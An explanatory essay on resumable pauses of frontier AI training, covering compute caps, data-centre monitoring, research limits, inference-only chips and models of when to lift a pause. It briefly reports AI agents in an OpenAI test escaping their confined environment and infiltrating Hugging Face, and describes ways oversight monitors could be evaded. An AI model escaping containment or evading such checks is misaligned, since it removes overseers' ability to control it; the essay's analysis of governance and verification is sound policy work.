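# Designing AI development pauses that can be lifted and reimposed

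## What a resumable pause is and where the proposals stand

A resumable pause is a halt on frontier training with stated rules for lifting and reimposing it. Frontier training means training AI models that are as capable as the strongest existing ones or more so, which means work on smaller models and everyday use of current ones can continue. Researchers and company executives have argued about pausing since 2023, but as of December 2026 nobody has tried it across the industry, so what is known about how such a pause would work comes from proposals, formal models, and moratoria in other fields.

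A resumable pause differs from several similar measures because it has rules for ending and reimposing it. A permanent ban ends only if it is repealed. In a slowdown, training continues at a lower rate, so there is nothing to restart. A company may also hold back a single model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in 2026 when it limited the release of its Mythos model over cybersecurity threats, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Anthropic had already trained Mythos by then, and its rivals kept training their own models. People use the word "pause" loosely for most of these measures, so it helps to ask what stops and what would start it again.

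### Training, computing power and alignment

A developer trains a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT is running a model, and would notice little under a halt on frontier training except that no better version came out.

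Frontier training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and how long they run. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine Nautilus in November 2026 that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra.

Models also improve because researchers find methods that get more out of the same chips. This algorithmic progress multiplies with compute. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. If developers use 3 times as much compute and their methods become 3 times as efficient, the effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9. Suppose that this is one year's progress, and that a pause then holds compute still while research on methods continues at the same rate. After one year, a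 training run of the old size would be worth three of the old runs. After two years it would be worth nine, which is a full year of unrestricted progress. Nobody may make that run during the pause, so the gain builds up unused. This is called overhang, meaning progress in chips or methods that accumulates during a pause and that developers can use at once when it ends. Because better methods multiply the effect of compute, a halt on training does not by itself hold the field in place.

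Most advocates want a pause to provide time for alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue only the aims its developers intend. An alignment failure dominated the debate in autumn 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that during testing at OpenAI, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision) broke out of their confined environment, reached the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code.

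Alignment research can continue during a halt because much of it needs only existing models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an experiment of this sort. The company gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. Humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

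Agents that can do safety research can also do capability research. Anthropic routinely gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as real-world training gains. Even so, a halt that leaves existing models running also lets a growing part of algorithmic research continue, and the overhang could build up faster than it would have in 2023.

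### From the 2023 letter to pacing the frontier

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and executives signed it, including Elon Musk. Critics replied that stopping would hamper innovation and give an advantage to whoever continued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*. The letter set a minimum length for the pause but no end date, which never mattered because the laboratories did not heed the call, as the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) acknowledges.

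In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory work but a weaker one about institutions. Anthropic itself observes that the inspection regimes of earlier arms control took decades to build, and people could have started building similar regimes for AI without an advanced model to study.

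Anthropic promised a pause in September 2023, in the first version of its scaling policy, which paired levels of capability with levels of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models got ahead of the safeguards. This was a resumable pause for one company that would start when a threshold was crossed and end when safeguards were adequate.

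The company withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave the ambiguity of its thresholds as one reason. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are released before such studies finish. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and said that no company could achieve some of the safeguards alone. It cited a judgement by the research organisation RAND that the strictest standard of protection against theft of model weights was "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if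 competitors are blazing ahead".

The Los Angeles Times summed up the new position as no more pausing without a significant lead, but the July 2026 version of the policy is a little less absolute. It concerns "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost or that plausibly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic commits to delay in two cases. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. That delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may also end when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so training could resume with the risk unchanged. The second case is when all the competitors with such models can make a strong argument that the risk is contained and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of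 theirs. In other cases Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing, which does not commit it to do so.

Just over three months after dropping the promise, Anthropic returned to the subject in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, and wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They argued that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change which laboratory was ahead, and that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the others. Anthropic expected to join if such checks existed.

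It is disputed whether compliance with a pause can be reliably verified. Favaro and Clark consider training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. Fithian thinks that cheating on the scale needed to advance the frontier would be very difficult, because it would tie up so much hardware for so long. They may be talking about different things, since a hall of 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than the calculation running on them. Fithian grants that the tools for checking the calculation are still in development.

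In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other laboratories, though rivals might refuse. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed it had already paused some internal training runs. Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, proposes three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But he writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so his plan is a slowdown and needs no restart rule.

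In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He proposes legislation instead, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This is hard to reconcile with his company's June call for an option to pause, unless he is rejecting only a pause that leaves China out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on 2 December, reads the objection about authoritarian states that way. He asks Amodei to say outright whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, and suspects that he would not.

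### Reactions, and what is in force

Altman agreed with the September essay and promised to admit independent evaluators. Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work. The Business Times noted that nobody knew whether antitrust enforcers would let the companies coordinate their pace. Others doubted the companies' motives, with Anthropic close to going public.

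The two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, were less receptive. President Trump dismissed the executives' warnings as "negative forces", and several Republicans feared that regulation would let China win, according to Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026). China was wary of any American attempt to impose a regulatory framework. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto Romero quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance. Amodei's plan included tighter controls on chip exports to China, which made that interpretation easy.

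On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee all of this. None of these four commitments limits training. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* explains that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump said at the signing, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and that he thought there would probably be no second place.

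As of December 2026, little exists beyond the accord, Anthropic's conditional promises, the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit, and a hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz complains that the evaluators' access so far falls short of an employee's. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, has not become law. Nautilus reported in November that the US and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Neither country has a rule that obliges every frontier developer to stop training, so there is no pause to lift or reimpose.

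### Whether the ending has to come first

Some advocates of a halt think that planning how it would end is a distraction. The AI researcher David Krueger thinks the world should stop first and decide afterwards whether and how to resume. He argues that people who disagree about AI's place in society can still agree to stop, and that demanding a complete plan would split them before they achieved anything. He also thinks that everyone should have a say in what follows, and that the public needs time to learn enough about AI to take part in that decision. He concedes that the lack of a plan would matter if uncertainty about what comes afterwards kept the pause from happening.

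His critics think that it would. A government that gives up a lead, or the hope of catching up, will want to know when the obligation ends and who decides. Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Without an agreed test, the first party to convince itself that training is safe again may resume, and the others will follow. If lifting the halt requires everyone's consent, any one party can block it, and the pause becomes a permanent ban that nobody agreed to. Governments can foresee both outcomes before they sign. Only one recent proposal in this group specifies a length. Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday described to Nautilus a halt of perhaps ten years, which assumes that the United States and China each want to stop if they can verify that the other has.

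Nobody has tested this with states, but Anthropic's policy is a small example of deciding later. In 2023 the company defined its lower safety levels in detail and deliberately left the upper ones mostly blank until it understood more. As its models approached those upper levels, Anthropic concluded that it could either define them honestly and risk being unable to comply, or define them so that compliance was easy. It rewrote the policy instead. This counts against Krueger, because Anthropic faced the postponed decision under intense commercial and political pressure. But Anthropic and its rivals were training throughout, and a halt that bound everyone would relieve some of that pressure. Defining levels early also caused problems, since Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed the lower thresholds it had already set.

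I think a pause agreement should settle some terms before anyone stops, but it shouldn't have to include a finished test for lifting the pause. Negotiators could agree on the first day who decides whether to lift it, and what happens if those people cannot agree, without knowing much about future models. The test itself could wait for research done during the pause. Governments would then be signing before they knew how hard the test would be to pass, and some would probably refuse.

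## Choosing what to stop, and how easily each restriction can be reversed

Governments could lift some restrictions on AI in a day, but others would take years to undo, so the choice of what to stop partly determines how a pause can end. Most proposals start with a compute cap, a legal limit on the computing power used to train one model, and add some mix of data-centre monitoring, limits on research and control of chip production.

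The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses all four. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until it can be built safely. Scher and colleagues think the halt could last decades.

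The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Outside monitored facilities, nobody may gather more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also bans research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. The council in charge would start with only the United States and China, partly because a small council can change the rules faster.

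The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The draft would forbid anyone to train models like these, though people could keep using the existing ones. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

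The limit on chips supports the limit on training. If each H100 sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, 16 of them reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

### Compute caps

To cap training compute, a government or treaty body sets a limit and requires developers to declare any run that might approach it. Inspectors check the declaration by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, and the developer has to stop before the total reaches the limit. The authorities can lift the cap by raising or repealing the limit, and reimpose it by lowering the limit again, without anyone having to move or rebuild equipment. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so a stopped run can resume from the last copy.

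Two events in 2026 give an idea of how quickly a restriction can be imposed or lifted. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its Astra model was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June and had taken it offline by Friday, after a letter from the US Department of Commerce restricted foreign access to it. The department was using its export-control powers against a finished model. A halt on training would probably need its own legal basis, and passing a new law takes much longer than using existing powers.

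*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a rule that would be even simpler to administer. Its first option is a pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. The group regards this as a stopgap until there are rules that allow training to resume. A regulator could end the pause by reducing the required share from 100%.

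Reimposing a cap does nothing about the models trained while it was lifted. Developers can delete a model, but inspectors would struggle to prove that no copy of its weights remains. The LessWrong post *we need a hardware moratorium now* points out that nobody can recall weights that have leaked.

### Why a compute cap leaks

A fixed cap on training compute permits more capable models every year because training methods improve. If efficiency tripled each year, the hypothetical rate in Anthropic's policy, then after two years a run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be equivalent to a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the original efficiency. That is nearly twice the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B.

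To keep the permitted capability constant, regulators would have to divide the cap by three every year. It would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² in a little over four years, because 3⁴·² is about 100. By then, someone with 16 H100s could reach in a week, without asking permission, the capability that required the full 10²⁴ allowed by the treaty when the pause began.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a panel of experts regularly revise the cap. The panel would give new models a broad set of capability tests and lower the cap when a model reached a given score with less compute than its predecessors had needed. This is reasonable, but the panel can learn that the cap is too high only after somebody has trained the more efficient model. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise.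 A margin would also help with the delay.

Developers can also improve a model's performance without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists several methods: having the model answer many times and picking the best answer, letting it reason at length, combining several models, or giving it tools and letting it work as an agent. It concludes that models trained below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can reach frontier-level performance this way. A cap on training would not restrict any of these methods. Regulators could limit inference too, but then the pause would begin to affect ordinary users.

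A cap also does not slow chip production. Total computing power keeps growing during a pause that everyone obeys, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes, and this would make a later violation faster.

### Monitored data centres

To enforce a cap, inspectors need to know where the chips are and what they are calculating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how they could find out. Inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave. This could begin immediately if governments granted access. The operator then keeps a register of what its chips do, and inspectors verify it, for example by rerunning some of the declared calculations in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to hide a large training run.

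Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, which takes a lot of bandwidth, whereas answering questions only requires the model to receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to everything else. Such groups can each run a model but cannot efficiently work together to train a large one. The method needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. Operators could presumably lift the restriction in days or weeks, largely by restoring the connections. More elaborate tools would take longer to introduce. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers would need less than two years to design and test a secure processor that checks a neighbouring chip's work, and could then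 retrofit it to existing chips.

In 2024 they doubted that inspectors could tell training from inference by power consumption if a well-resourced state was trying to deceive them. The results in Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, are more encouraging. Kimpson clipped a sensor around the supply cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the hardware was idle, training or running a model. He fitted a statistical model to the permitted activities alone, so that anything unfamiliar would set off an alarm, and then tried five ways of disguising training. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals that contained prohibited training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

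The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If inspectors put a separate monitor on each of 100,000 chips and saw the same rate, they would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would have to combine readings before acting on them. Kimpson found a more serious weakness. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the initial recording of permitted work, the monitor can miss hidden training later and give no sign that anything is wrong. Developers will probably install new chips when a pause is lifted, and inspectors will need a recording of permitted work on those chips, made without hidden training, before they can enforce the limits again.

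For this reason, monitoring should continue when the limits on training end. US export controls show the risk of regulating chip sales without tracking the chips afterwards. Smugglers reportedly got $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into restricted countries in the three months to July 2025, according to *5G CATS* (2026). In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business over an alleged scheme to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Investigators reconstructed such cases from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips had gone. *The Closing Window* (2026) classes the loss of the ability to track existing hardware as difficult to reverse, and finds that new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold. A government that stopped inspections when training resumed might need months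 or years to count the chips again, and there would be more of them to find.

### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research because better methods gradually make a compute cap ineffective. Governments would define the prohibited work in law and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to frontier companies and read-only access to their messages, work logs, code and computing records. Inspectors with that much access could probably verify compliance with quite specific rules, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research by themselves.

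AI agents complicate enforcement because they can do some of the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes software that would scan every prompt and output for signs of prohibited work. The software would cover only monitored chips, and running a model takes relatively few chips, so regulators would have to monitor virtually every suitable cluster to have much confidence in the result. Users would also have to accept the authorities scanning their conversations.

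A government can lift a research ban in a day, but the research may take longer to recover. The team will still be there after a few weeks, but after several years many of its members will have taken other jobs, and those who return will have to relearn their tools and recruit new colleagues. Nobody has had to reassemble a frontier AI team after a long halt, so any estimate of the delay is guesswork. Allowing work on safety or existing models during the ban would keep some of the people and skills together.

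Reimposing a ban does not erase what people learned while it was lifted. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely. They train on the outputs of American models, copy proven efficiency gains, and pick up ideas from blog posts and gossip. By that estimate, they get about seven months of progress from outside, which a later ban could not take back. Inspectors could also spread knowledge. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the risks of their own treaty, and revoking an inspector's access would not undo a leak.

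### Chip production and the hardwired pause

Controlling chip production involves far fewer people. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that governments could halt production if they had to, because there are so few facilities to stop. A factory for frontier chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret. However, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that countries might eventually develop their own supply chains. Fithian, the Berkeley statistician, told Nautilus that China has come closest, but that it can build only the second-best type of lithography machine and still needs foreign components for other parts of the process.

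A halt on chip production does not affect the chips people already own, so if governments closed only the factories, existing data centres could go on training AI models for years. The halt would also be hard to lift. Idle factories might restart within months if their staff and suppliers were still available, but dismantled ones would take years. A single ASML machine fills containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to an article by three Berkeley professors in Mint, and everyone who needed a replacement would be waiting for the same supplier.

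The article summarises a proposal that would keep the factories open. Twenty-six researchers, including the three professors, published it in October 2026 as a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Governments would first stop factories from making chips that can train frontier models. They would register the existing ones and verify that nobody was using them for frontier training. Factories would meanwhile switch to inference-only chips. As these became plentiful, governments would phase out the old chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race. The ten-year halt that Fithian and Holliday have in mind is based on this plan.

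Inference-only chips work because training a model involves operations that running it doesn't. During training, chips also have to calculate how each weight contributed to an error, and then change the weights. Holliday explains that the new chips would restrict the operations needed for training and specialise in those needed for inference, so even a large number of them would be of little practical use for training. Manufacturers could also make chips that run only models that have met safety standards. Krueger (2026), another co-author, argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that stealing or smuggling such chips would then do little to advance the frontier.

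One version of this chip already exists. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has built the weights of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, permanently into a chip made by TSMC. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the company reports that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200. The largest models have trillions of weights, and at 8 billion weights per chip, a model with one trillion would need 125 chips. Manufacturers have had little reason to build such hardware for frontier models because a better model soon replaces each one. A pause would remove that problem, but widespread use of these chips would make dangerous flaws harder to fix. If researchers discovered such a flaw in a model built into millions of chips, its owners could make limited corrections through small add-on components called adapters, and would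 otherwise have to replace the chips.

Other designs would take longer. Scher and Thiergart listed inference-only chips among the technologies governments should start developing early, and expected most of the tools they reviewed to need years of research. Until the new chips arrive, a hardwired pause depends on the same inspections as any other pause.

Krueger reports that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. Fithian notes that purchases leave a paper trail, because a business that spends $10 million on computers will normally declare them to reduce its taxes. The remaining 0.1% still matters because it leaves 10,000 of every 10 million chips unaccounted for, about a tenth of the number Fithian thinks Astra needed. If training efficiency tripled every year, 10,000 chips could match Astra's training run after about two years. After ten years, training would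 be about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times more efficient, and two chips would be enough.

A ten-year pause is therefore not credible if methods keep improving at that rate. The professors say in Mint that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training efficiency improves, and that pace matters more than how many chips governments find. Progress might slow considerably once researchers could no longer test their ideas in large training runs. But inference-only chips would make it cheaper to run AI agents, which can also look for better methods, so a long hardwired pause probably also needs limits on research.

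Ending such a pause would also be slow. Once the old chips are gone, nobody would have the hardware to train a frontier model. Factories would have to go back to making training-capable chips, and developers would have to buy and install hundreds of thousands of them, which would probably take more than a year. The factories and their engineers would at least have kept working during the pause. The professors also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared projects, which would maintain some of the expertise.

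Some companies would also resist a restart. The owners of inference-only chips would lose money if new models appeared that their hardware could not run. The professors warn that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevented it, and such companies would have good reason to prolong the pause. If governments restarted training and later wanted to stop it again, they could halt production at once, but would then have to find, monitor and phase out every chip made in between.

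### The Compute Pause Button and the trade-off

Al Ramiah and colleagues combine several of these restrictions in what they call a Compute Pause Button. The first group consists of technical controls on the chips themselves, including built-in limits on FLOP, licences that a chip needs to run, fixed groups of chips that cannot join larger clusters, and locks that restrict which models can run. The second group makes chips traceable through a global registry, checks on buyers, and records of who has held each chip. The third group is regulatory and consists of export controls and production limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the system to fail if any one of the three groups is missing.

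Al Ramiah and colleagues explain how it would operate by analogy with taxes. A government first writes the rules, much as a tax code defines what people owe. It then enforces them, partly in advance, as when an employer withholds tax from wages. For AI, a chip without a licence would not run, or a cluster would shut down automatically at the limit. Auditors later check for cheating, the authorities seize chips or impose fines, and regulators revise the rules based on what they have learned. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of this is not ready to deploy, especially the changes to hardware.

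Some restrictions in a pause would take much longer to lift or reimpose than others. Repealing an export control takes a signature, while a FLOP limit built permanently into a chip lasts as long as the chip does. Engineers could make the limit adjustable instead. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls for chips that normally run at full speed and slow down only when necessary. Regulators could then lift or reimpose a pause by sending a signed code, but anyone who stole the signing key could lift it too. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar weakness in chips that report their own location, since someone who extracts a chip's private key can falsify the location it reports.

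Licences that expire partly avoid this problem. If each licence covers only a limited period or amount of computing, regulators can reimpose a pause by not renewing licences, and the chips stop when their current ones run out. Short licences stop the chips sooner, but a fault or dispute at the licensing office could then shut down lawful work.

Physical limits are generally harder to evade than legal ones, but slower to lift. A resumable pause can use both for different purposes. The chip register and production controls would stay in force during the pause and after development restarts, because they take so long to rebuild. Governments would raise and lower the compute cap instead. This is less secure than a hardwired pause, since chips that can train AI models would still exist, but governments could reverse it in days.

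Nobody has timed these steps in a real AI pause, so the entries below are rough estimates.

| Restriction | Speed of lifting | Speed of reimposition | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | About a day after the decision | Days if the legal powers remain, much longer if they need a new law | Easy without monitoring, and easier each year as methods improve |
| Monitored data centres | Days or weeks to remove limits on use | Days or weeks if the chip register is current, months or years if it has lapsed | Hard at declared sites, easier with hidden chips |
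| Limits on research | A day in law, possibly years for teams that have dispersed | Days in law, but people keep the methods they have learned | Fairly easy for a small group with few chips |
| Halt on chip production | Months if factories are idle, years if they are dismantled | Days to stop production, with no effect on existing chips | Very hard to build a secret factory, easy to keep using old chips |
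| Hardwired pause | Probably more than a year | Days to stop production, years to phase out chips made since the restart | Hard at first, easier as training needs fewer chips |

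## Restarting too early or too late: how to weigh the two errors

Whoever has the power to lift a pause can make two mistakes. They can restart while the next systems are still likely to cause a catastrophe that more research would have prevented, or they can keep waiting after research has stopped reducing the risk by much, while people die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured. Restarting too early may be impossible to undo, while waiting too long is harder to notice because there is no obvious moment at which it becomes the worse choice. Nobody has yet ended an AI pause, so the estimates below all come from models.

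### A simple stopping rule

Suppose that a restart leads directly to a system that might kill everyone, and call the probability of this r(t) if the restart comes after t years. Research reduces the risk by the same proportion each year, so r(t) = r₀e^(−kt), where r₀ is the risk at the beginning and k is the speed of safety progress. Waiting is also dangerous. Each year brings a background risk m of dying from something else, so the chance of surviving t years of waiting is e^(−mt). If the system works, it removes that background risk. The chance of a good outcome is then:

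W(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − r(t))

A little more waiting changes this chance in two ways. It lowers the risk of catastrophe at a rate of k × r(t), and it costs m × (1 − r(t)), because a death during the wait only changes the outcome if the restart would have gone well. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the cost. The two are equal when the risk has fallen to:

r* = m / (m + k)

This happens after ln(r₀/r*)/k years. If the risk is already below r* at the beginning, the best choice is to restart immediately.

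If the initial risk is 50% and k = 0.2, for example, so the risk falls by about 18% a year, the answer depends on m. People disagree about m mainly because they disagree about whose survival matters.

| Yearly background risk (m) | What it represents | Risk at which to restart (r*) | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | A person with an average of 40 years left to live | 11% | 7.5 years |
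| 0.75% | The share of the world's population that dies each year | 3.6% | 13 years |
| 0.1% | A civilisation with a 10% chance of being destroyed in a century, leaving AI aside | 0.5% | 23 years |

The background risk in the first row is 25 times that in the last, but the wait is only about a third as long. The best wait is longest when safety research moves at an intermediate speed, because very fast research finishes early and very slow research isn't worth waiting for. With m at 0.75%, the best wait is about 7 years if k is 0.5, 27 years if k is 0.05, and 15 years if k is 0.01. If k is below 0.0075, there is no reason to wait, even though the risk is still 50%.

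The model also gives a rough comparison of the two errors. With m at 0.75%, the best time to restart is after 13 years, which gives an 87% chance of a good outcome. Restarting five years early lowers that chance to 85%, and restarting five years late lowers it to 86%. With a ten-year error, the chance is 72% if the restart is early and 84% if it is late. A very early restart is worse because the risk of catastrophe falls steeply at first, whereas each extra year at the end lowers the chance of a good outcome by at most 0.75%. People who are unsure of the best date should therefore lean towards a later one, provided that research is still making progress.

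The model leaves out a lot. It treats r₀ and k as known, and assumes that the risk keeps falling towards zero indefinitely and that everyone obeys the pause. It counts deaths as the only harm from delay, so it ignores any improvement in the lives of people who survive the wait. It also treats all the danger of a restart as a single event, although the point of a resumable pause is that developers could restart in steps and stop again.

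### Bostrom's timing models

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out a fuller version of this trade-off. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and leaves future generations to later work. He argues that for these people, building superintelligence is like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that medicine developed by a safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old.

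In his first model, the only choice is between launching now and never launching. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Neither figure helps much in deciding when to end a pause, since the alternative to restarting today is usually restarting later.

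His second model allows for waiting. Its formula is almost the same as the simple one above, with m set at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. These selected results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the delay that maximises life expectancy.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
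| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom tests several sets of assumptions and concludes that the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years in the basic model. It rises to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. Adding an aversion to gambling with their lives raises it to 8.4 years. Under these fairly cautious assumptions, a launch after 8.4 years still has a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

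The assumed death rate of 2.5% a year matters more than these adjustments. In a population of 8 billion, it implies 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population. The rates differ because most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, whereas a constant rate spreads deaths evenly from the first year. The harm of a short wait depends on how many people die during it, so the lower rate is more suitable. Putting 0.75% into Bostrom's formula raises the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years at 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, and from 9.4 years to about 20 at 50% risk. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best delay probably lies in between. Even so, the short delays in this part of the paper depend heavily on an assumption that overstates the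 harm of waiting.

#### Stages of safety progress

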